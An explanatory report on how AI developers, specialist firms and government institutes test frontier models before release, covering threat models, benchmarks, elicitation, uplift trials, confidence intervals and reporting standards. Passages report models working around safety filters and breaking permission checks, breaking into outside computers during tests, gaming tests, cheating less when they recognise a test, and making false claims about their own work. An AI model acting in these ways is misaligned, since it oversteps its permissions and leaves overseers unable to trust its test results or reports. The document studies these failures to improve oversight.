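# Testing and reviewing AI models before release: methods, reviewers and voluntary collaboration

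## What pre-release testing, review and collaboration are for

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and explains laboratory methods, so there is no single job to check it against. Its developer finds out how well it does these things, and how it behaves while doing them, mostly by trying it. Staff and outsiders then review the results, and the company decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

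The practice centres on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best capability of their time. Definitions differ on how near. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art. The commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they did not require a company to test a new model that was the world's second best.

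### The basic terms

Tests of frontier models fall into three broad kinds, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has examples of each. A system card is a report that a company publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model, available to everyone as Fable with strict safeguards and to vetted users as Mythos with looser ones.

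A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. Anthropic judged that this model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people. On Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than the company's Claude Opus 5 but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a user past these safeguards, and Anthropic reported no sign of a critical one in Fable 5.1. The distinction between the three types of evaluation matters because the problems they find need different remedies. Better filters can help keep a criminal from using a dangerous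 capability, but they do much less about a model that misleads its own developers.

Red-teaming means searching for failures by acting as an adversary or a careless user would, and it can be used in any of these tests. A safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Third-party evaluation is testing by an organisation other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run. A frontier AI audit does both, using information that the company does not publish. All of these aim to provide assurance, which is justified confidence based on evidence that an outsider has reason to trust. A hospital or an insurer, for example, cannot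 rerun a developer's tests and has to rely on what others report about them.

### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

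The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" for every major public release within scope, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. They promised to publish reports that included their safety evaluations. They committed less firmly to sharing information, saying they would "work toward" exchanging it with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards, and would set up or join a forum for common standards. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

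No company promised to withhold a model if it tested badly. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (PBS, 2023) also noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Governments began setting up their own testing bodies that November, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and helping companies, governments and academics exchange information. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as "safe", or be responsible for release decisions. In the same week, the US government announced a similar body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. According to the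 US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would help develop testing standards and provide environments in which researchers could evaluate risks.

Eleven countries and the leading developers agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of four developers had yet to give the institute the early access they had agreed to. The institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

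Sixteen companies made the next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung Electronics, and others had joined by February 2025. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, went further than the White House list by committing each company to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below those thresholds, the company undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

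That is a promise to stop, but the company making it also sets the thresholds. Home governments have a say in them only "as appropriate", and the same qualifier applies to the company's duty to consider what outside evaluators find. The signatories renewed their pledge of external red-teaming. Each company need only explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders in judging the risks, the framework and its adherence to the framework.

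### Who does the testing

Developers do most pre-release testing themselves. The UK government observed in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, where no outsider could verify the results. Three years later, Anthropic still ran the majority of its tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. A company's own staff are well placed to test a model because they know it and have full access to it. Brundage and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a developer may fail to imagine how its system could do harm, and because it is competing for market position while judging whether its own product is too risky to sell. This conflict of interest can lead to pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early.

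A small group of specialist organisations works alongside the developers. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception and hidden aims in models. Irregular, a security company, focuses on cyberattacks. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of that risk.

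Government institutes can do some things that private testers cannot. The UK government argued that only states could run national security tests, which may require secret knowledge, for instance about weapons. It also hoped that its institute could pass information between companies, since competition law and trade secrecy discourage them from talking to one another directly.

Universities provide methods and people more often than they assess particular models. The American institute began with a consortium that included academic partners, and the British one hired the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to direct its research on AI's effects on society.

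### From training to release

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 began as a single training run. Anthropic trained the model on a large mixture of internet text, other datasets and machine-generated data, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. During training, the company saved snapshots, which are copies of the model at one moment, and it also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A helpful-only version is useful for capability tests because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Snapshots let testers begin before training ends, but a finding about an interim version may not hold for the finished one. Outside evaluators saw various iterations of the model, while most results in the system card come from the final snapshots.

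Companies often start using a model in their own work, a step called internal deployment, well before any customer sees it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its staff had access to an early version from late February. Before letting the model work more widely inside the company as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, Anthropic put it through a new 24-hour review of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. The company conceded that the long, networked tasks it was most concerned about were hard to test in advance.

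Internal use serves as a further test. Anthropic later found through monitoring that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety filters and broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. But internal use is also dangerous. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, and in its risk report on that model the company considered the possibility that a model might tamper with its systems, for instance by altering the results of safety research. A review timed for the public launch comes too late to prevent tampering during internal use.

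In a limited release, a developer gives a model only to chosen outsiders. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only in this way, to a small set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and planned to use what it learned in releasing later models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the successor, which the company released in two forms in June 2026. Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5. Everyone else got Fable 5, which has safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model and that trigger, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November release, which kept this split. Because the two forms share the same underlying model, a capability result for one holds for the other, but a safeguard result does not.

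Pre-deployment testing ends at general release, but a developer that runs the model on servers it manages can still tighten a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control because anyone can copy them, so it cannot recall the model if a danger emerges later.

Under the voluntary arrangements, it is the company that can stop the process at each of these points. Anthropic says outside evaluators' findings "contribute" to its launch decisions, and the British institute disclaimed responsibility for such decisions from the start. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to parts of the process.

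### Tested, tested well, acted on

Announcements of new models tend not to distinguish between whether anyone tested the model, whether the test was any good, and whether the result affected the decision. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Penn said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that it had been through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing. Readers can learn from this that the model was tested, but they would need more detail to judge the quality of the testing. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists details that would help, such as which internal groups and outside bodies carry out the tests, what resources they have, and how long they get.

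A test can also be too weak to answer the question it was designed for. Anthropic measured how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated, meaning that strong models score too near the top to be told apart. These objections are sensible, and Anthropic published them with the score. But Anthropic decided whether the result counted even though it stood to lose from an unwelcome one, and this kind of conflict of interest is a large part of the case for outside review.

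AI companies use "evaluation" to mean a test, but in established risk-management standards "risk evaluation" includes a decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies these standards to AI. The standards call gathering evidence about a danger "risk analysis". Risk evaluation comes afterwards, when someone compares the evidence with criteria fixed beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because of this difference in usage, readers can mistake a company's list of tests for a list of decisions about risk.

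Some evidence suggests that test results change what companies do. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview and decided against general release. It attributed the decision to the model's large jump in capabilities, though its safety framework had not required the restriction.

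## How a rigorous test is built and what its result can show

A test of a dangerous capability links a feared harm to a decision about a product. Someone describes the harm, sets a level of ability that would be worrying, and finds a safe task to stand in for the real one. Testers then get the best performance they can from the model, compare its score with what people can do, and work out the margin of error before anyone draws a conclusion and acts on it. Mistakes made early carry through to the end, so even a precise score can mislead if the task was badly chosen.

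Many leading developers test whether a chatbot could help people with little laboratory experience make a dangerous virus. This concern makes a good example because researchers have studied every step of the chain, including the expensive ones.

### From a feared harm to a threshold

A threat model describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and which of the AI's abilities would help them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger, gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 that tries to make a known pathogen. In this example, the main barrier for such groups is specialised laboratory technique.

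If lack of technique is the main barrier to causing harm, testers should find out whether the model gives good advice on laboratory work. If the main barrier is getting hold of materials, a model could do well on every laboratory test and add little to the danger, or do badly and still help people obtain them. Threats that nobody has identified also go untested. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and products around it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

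The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer would start to worry. Companies tend to word it loosely, for example as "meaningful" help to a person with basic training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no consensus on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. Even an apparently clear definition, such as doubling the chance of success, doesn't determine how many more attacks would succeed. If 50 in 1,000 groups attempting an attack would succeed with the internet alone, a model that doubles their chances adds 50 successes, but if only one would succeed, it adds one. A relative threshold therefore needs an estimate of how well people do without AI, and for real attacks that estimate is mostly guesswork.

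### A task that stands in for the real one

Testers cannot responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they use a proxy, a safer task that they expect to predict performance on the dangerous one. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, models have to work out what has gone wrong in laboratory procedures.

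Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the tester cares about. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not observe directly, such as personality. In the virus example, a valid test would cover the whole range of skills in the threat model, including those that are hard to write questions about. Its scores would rise with scores on other tests of laboratory knowledge, but not just because a model had become better at multiple choice. They would also predict how well people do in a laboratory when they use the model, though checking this would take months of laboratory work.

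Research benchmarks often lack rigor. Bean and 28 other reviewers examined 445 of them from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Only about 53% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many relied at least partly on data chosen for convenience. For example, a benchmark of problems from a calculator-free mathematics exam contains numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so it gives little evidence of how a model handles harder numbers. The review covered academic benchmarks rather than companies' own danger tests, but developers use several academic benchmarks when they test for biological risk.

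A test's answer format can matter as much as the content of its questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives a clear example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's figures alone would suggest that o3 was no better at virology than o1. The two versions probably gave different results because both models had reached the ceiling of the easier format, although OpenAI had also used an early edition with slightly different questions.

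Testers tend to choose poor proxies because they are convenient. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that automating scoring favours abilities that a machine can score easily. The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out trials with people, adversarial testing and tests of what a model tends to do. NIST, the American standards agency, also started with automated tests. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 and acknowledged that benchmarks cannot meet every aim. Official advice is therefore most developed for the tests that are easiest to run, which are often the furthest from the feared harm.

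### Getting the model to do its best

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in a test by writing clear prompts, supplying tools, allowing enough computation and sometimes training the model further. A model that correctly answers hard virology questions it has not seen before is able to answer them, but if it gets them wrong, it may lack the knowledge or the tester may have failed to draw it out. The score alone does not show which. Under-elicitation can therefore make a dangerous model look safe, because a model that could help someone make a weapon may get the same score as one that could not.

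Many ordinary faults can make a model score below its actual ability. The model may misread an ambiguous instruction, give a right answer in a format the scoring program rejects, or refuse and have the refusal counted as a wrong answer. It may need a tool the tester has not provided. The hosting company may be running a compressed or misconfigured copy, so the International Network advises testers to compare early results with published scores and investigate large gaps.

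A less obvious fault is stopping a test too soon. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use on each task. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined the effect of raising that cap. About 8% of the institute's narrower cyberattack tasks needed at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some needed up to 50 million. The paper also estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a cap of 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with a cap of 50 million.

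A low token cap reduces scores most on long tasks, because they use the most tokens. UK AISI has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system kept rising with computing effort, with no plateau observed. A score that is still rising when the test ends is a lower bound on what the model can do.

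How far this carries over to the virus example is less clear. Extra computing effort helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program to see whether it fails. On a benchmark of health questions, every model UK AISI tested stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Laboratory advice may be more like the health questions, since a chatbot cannot look at the cells to check its answer. But testers have to raise the cap on computing effort to find out, and a real group of attackers could spend weeks on the problem.

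Testers can also push a score too high. Someone who tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, perhaps 70% to 80% for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% left untouched until the final run. Models can also inflate scores by finding the answers online or disabling a check that they are failing. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, its score can end up too high or too low.

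### With and without safeguards

A commercial chatbot refuses many questions about pathogens, and separate filters may block others. Testing that version measures the model and its safeguards together. A low score could mean that the model is weak at virology, or that it is strong but the safeguards blocked its answers. In the second case, the danger returns once someone finds a jailbreak, steals the model's weights, or removes the safeguards from a model with public weights.

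Developers therefore run capability tests on the helpful-only version, with the filters off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers need this access too. A tester who has only the public product may mistake its guardrails for the limit of the model's ability, and may hit usage limits before collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

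The version for sale still needs its own tests, which show what a customer would get, how well the safeguards withstand attack, and how much legitimate work they block. The difference between the two versions' scores roughly measures how much protection the safeguards provide, at least against the attacks the testers tried. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions and criticise publishing results only for models with safeguards, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

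The helpful-only version of a model may not be the most capable one. McCaslin and colleagues cite two tests of an OpenAI model in which the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals also makes the model somewhat less capable. A cautious developer would use the higher of the two scores as its estimate of the model's capability.

### Scoring against people

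A reader can learn little from a score of 44% on a virology test without knowing how people do on it. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological benchmarks only with those of earlier Gemini models. The comparison showed progress but not whether the model's abilities were worrying. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini did better than the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

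Baselines can also be misleading. The experts in that comparison took the harder, multiple-answer form of the virology test, while Gemini took the single-answer form, which gave the model an advantage. A fair baseline also depends on who the people were, how long they had, whether they could look things up, and whether they had a reason to try hard. UK AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience they typically require, from apprentice level (less than a year) to expert level (ten years or more), which is easier for an outsider to interpret than "above human average".

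Multiple-choice answers can be marked automatically, but written laboratory advice needs a judge, which is increasingly another AI model. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that such judges can recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. The usual precaution is to have human experts mark a sample and to report how often they agree with the AI judge. Experts also disagree with each other, so a developer that uses several should report their disagreement too.

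The number of attempts also changes what a score means, so the right way to score depends on the threat model. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of solving the problem at least once in ten. The 65% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can tell when an answer works, but the figure is closer to 10% for a novice who cannot tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one.

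### Trials with volunteers

Comparing a model with an expert shows whether the model has the expert's knowledge. But the threat model was about novices, who have to ask the right questions, spot the wrong answers and then do the work by hand. A human uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people do this. Researchers randomly give some people an AI model and others only existing tools, such as internet search. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do.

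Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind for laboratory biology, from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together resembled making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team had registered the trial's design in advance.

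The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, a range compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

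Other results leaned in AI's favour. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. Still, it probably rules out a very large effect for AI models and users like these.

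The trial also raises doubts about using question-and-answer benchmarks to predict how much a model helps novices in practice. Models that did better than experts on written questions made little measurable difference to whether novices finished the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. In DNA assembly, the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. The result may also reflect how participants used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, and a more practised group might have got more help from the same models. But people who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

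Trials also have limits. This one left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. It took eight weeks to run, and the results were published six months later, by which time developers had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

A cheaper option is to run the trial on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked through written biology tests over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience tried longer coding tasks, typically one each. This kind of trial can show whether novices can get knowledge out of a model, but not whether they can use it in a lab.

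### The margin of error

Suppose that a model answers 60 of 100 virology questions correctly, and that its developer had decided to worry at 65%. The model seems to be below the line. But the 100 questions are a sample of all the questions that the developer could have asked, and another 100 would have given a somewhat different score. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

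√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a score of 60% on 100 questions (p = 0.6, n = 100), the standard error is 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 50% to 70%, so the result cannot rule out a true rate of 65%. Ruling that out would take a score of 55% or lower on 100 questions, or a score of 60% on about 370 questions.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and they often are not. If the 100 questions cover 20 laboratory procedures, with five questions on each, a model that understands a procedure will tend to get all five right. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The interval then widens to about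 43% to 77%, and the 100 questions provide only about as much information as 33 independent ones. Asking each question several times reduces the noise from a model's inconsistent answers, but it does not increase the number of independent questions.

Whether this sampling error applies depends on what the score is for. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. Accuracy on the larger set has a wider interval because it includes the chance involved in which questions ended up in the benchmark. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on the larger set. Accuracy on the larger set is the relevant measure for a danger test, because an attacker will not stick to the benchmark's questions.

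Published scores often come without a confidence interval. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87 is not a good reason to think the rival is better. The interval was calculated with Wilson's method, a common refinement of the simple formula that works better for scores near 0% or 100%. The simple formula would have given 76% to 90%.

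The simple formula for the standard error breaks down when a test finds no failures, because it gives zero, as if the tester were certain. Yet zero failures is the result developers most like to report about their safeguards. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n.

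If testers put 500 dangerous requests to a model and its safeguards stop every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or up to 6,000 failures in a million similar requests. To lower that upper bound to one in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure. The bound also covers only requests like the ones tested, whereas attackers look for requests that nobody has tested. Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 0.6%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 45% chance of getting through at least once.

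Long tasks are expensive to run, so testers may run one only ten times. If the model fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. UK AISI had the opposite problem with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which succeeded at nearly all of its longest narrow cyber tasks (up to 12 hours of human work). The institute could say that the models' time horizons were long, but its error bars were very wide at the upper end because it had no harder tasks that the models might fail.

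None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the test's design. If a model refused a third of the questions, or the questions tested the wrong skills, asking ten times as many would produce a narrower interval around the wrong number.

### From a score to a decision

Low and high scores on the same test are rarely equally informative. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test that is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, and on which undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly cannot give expert help in the laboratory. A higher score is only weak evidence that it can, so further testing is needed. A test would have to be at least as hard as the real task to show that a model has the capability. A laboratory trial comes closer to meeting that standard.

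Assessing models has become harder as they have improved. When models failed easy tests, a developer could show cheaply that they lacked a dangerous capability. If a model beats experts on every set of written questions, those tests cannot show that it is safe, so the developer must either run slow, expensive trials or assume that the model has the capability.

A developer that wants to rule out a capability should compare its threshold with the upper end of the score's margin of error, not with the score itself. In the example of 60 correct answers out of 100, the upper end is 70% and the threshold is 65%, so the developer has not ruled the capability out. It can treat the threshold as crossed, run more questions, or accept the risk. Similarly, a trial that finds no significant difference between two groups has not shown that there is no difference. Hong and colleagues' main result could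 not exclude a doubling of success, so a developer that had set its threshold at a doubling would have learned little from it.

Whether to restrict or release a model depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Restricting a safe model reduces its developer's sales and deprives users of something useful, while releasing a dangerous one could contribute to deaths. Testers can estimate how likely each error is, but how much risk to accept is a value judgement, which the company usually makes. Setting the threshold before the results arrive at least makes it harder to change afterwards.

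### What a report has to disclose

Outsiders can check very little of this unless the developer writes it down. McCaslin and colleagues drew up a reporting standard, STREAM, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and most of them would also suit tests for other dangers. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting. A developer could satisfy every criterion by fully describing a bad test, but readers could then see that the test was bad.

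Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that at least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full. None gave an example question, described elicitation in full, or stated concretely what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of the time.

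There are good reasons to keep some details secret. Questions about weapons could help people build them, and published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. ISED recommends publishing how testers built and checked a set of questions, even when the questions stay private.

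The following checklist draws mainly on STREAM, with additions from the International Network and ISED. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, proposes a bare minimum of three facts: the exact model version, the capability that the paper makes claims about, and whether the model used its reasoning mode. They take about two sentences to state. A fuller report on a danger test should disclose:

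- who might cause the harm and how, which ability the test measures, and why that ability bears on the threat;
- the scores that would rule the capability in or out, and whether the developer chose them before seeing the results;
- at least one example question and answer, with redactions if necessary, and how typical it is;
- the number of questions, how the testers selected them, the form of the answers, and any departure from the benchmark's recommended method;
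- who or what marked the answers, and how well the markers agreed with human experts or with one another;
- the exact version of the model, and how it differs from the one on sale;
- which safeguards were on or off, with results for both conditions where possible;
- the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped;
- whether the testers tuned their prompts on separate questions, and what they did to look for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test;
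- the average score with its confidence interval, the number of runs, and any allowance for related questions;
- how people did on the same test, who they were, and what time and tools they had;
- what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and any notable disagreement over the interpretation;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release;
- any financial or other ties between the testers and the developer.

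## How pre-release tests go wrong

A developer can report a test fully and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The model may recognise the test and behave better than it would with customers, or hide an ability the testers are trying to measure. The questions may be too easy to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Tests can also do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection.

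### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It causes the most trouble for propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave. Suppose a tester gives a model an easy chance to cheat and the model doesn't cheat. This is good evidence of how it will behave in actual use if it took the situation for real. But if it recognized the test, the result may only show that it can work out what testers want to see, and would look the same in a system card.

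Invented scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as a company that does not exist or a temptation that is too convenient. More capable models tend to be better at noticing these clues.

The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and count how often the model mentions being tested. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. By this count, Claude Opus 4.6 looked less aware than Opus 4.5. But Anthropic warned in its system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the newer model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. A falling count may therefore mean only that a model mentions fewer of the tests it notices.

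At Anthropic, an investigator now also reviews each transcript from the company's automated audit of behaviour using interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. An AI judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for the earlier models Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

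Awareness of being tested could have made the model more careful, led it to take a risk it considered harmless, or changed something unimportant. The 43% figure therefore does not mean that the model would have misbehaved in 43% of the scenarios if it had thought they were real. cheema complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

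If 1,000 audit scenarios produce no misconduct, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A rough correction is to exclude the 43% of scenarios in which awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices, which leaves 570 and raises the bound to about 0.5%. Even this bound is probably too optimistic, because a model may find it easiest to recognise the scenarios with the most serious temptations. The remaining 570 would then be mostly mild ones.

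A more direct approach is to change what the model knows about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

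These results come from one task after a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They do show how large the error could be. If the newer model had recognised the test, its measured rate of cheating would have been a fifth of the rate seen without the added line. The 34% could also be too low, because the model may have recognised some of the honeypots without being told. Across peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't a honeypot, and it made false claims about its own solutions. Its good record on honeypots may therefore be a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

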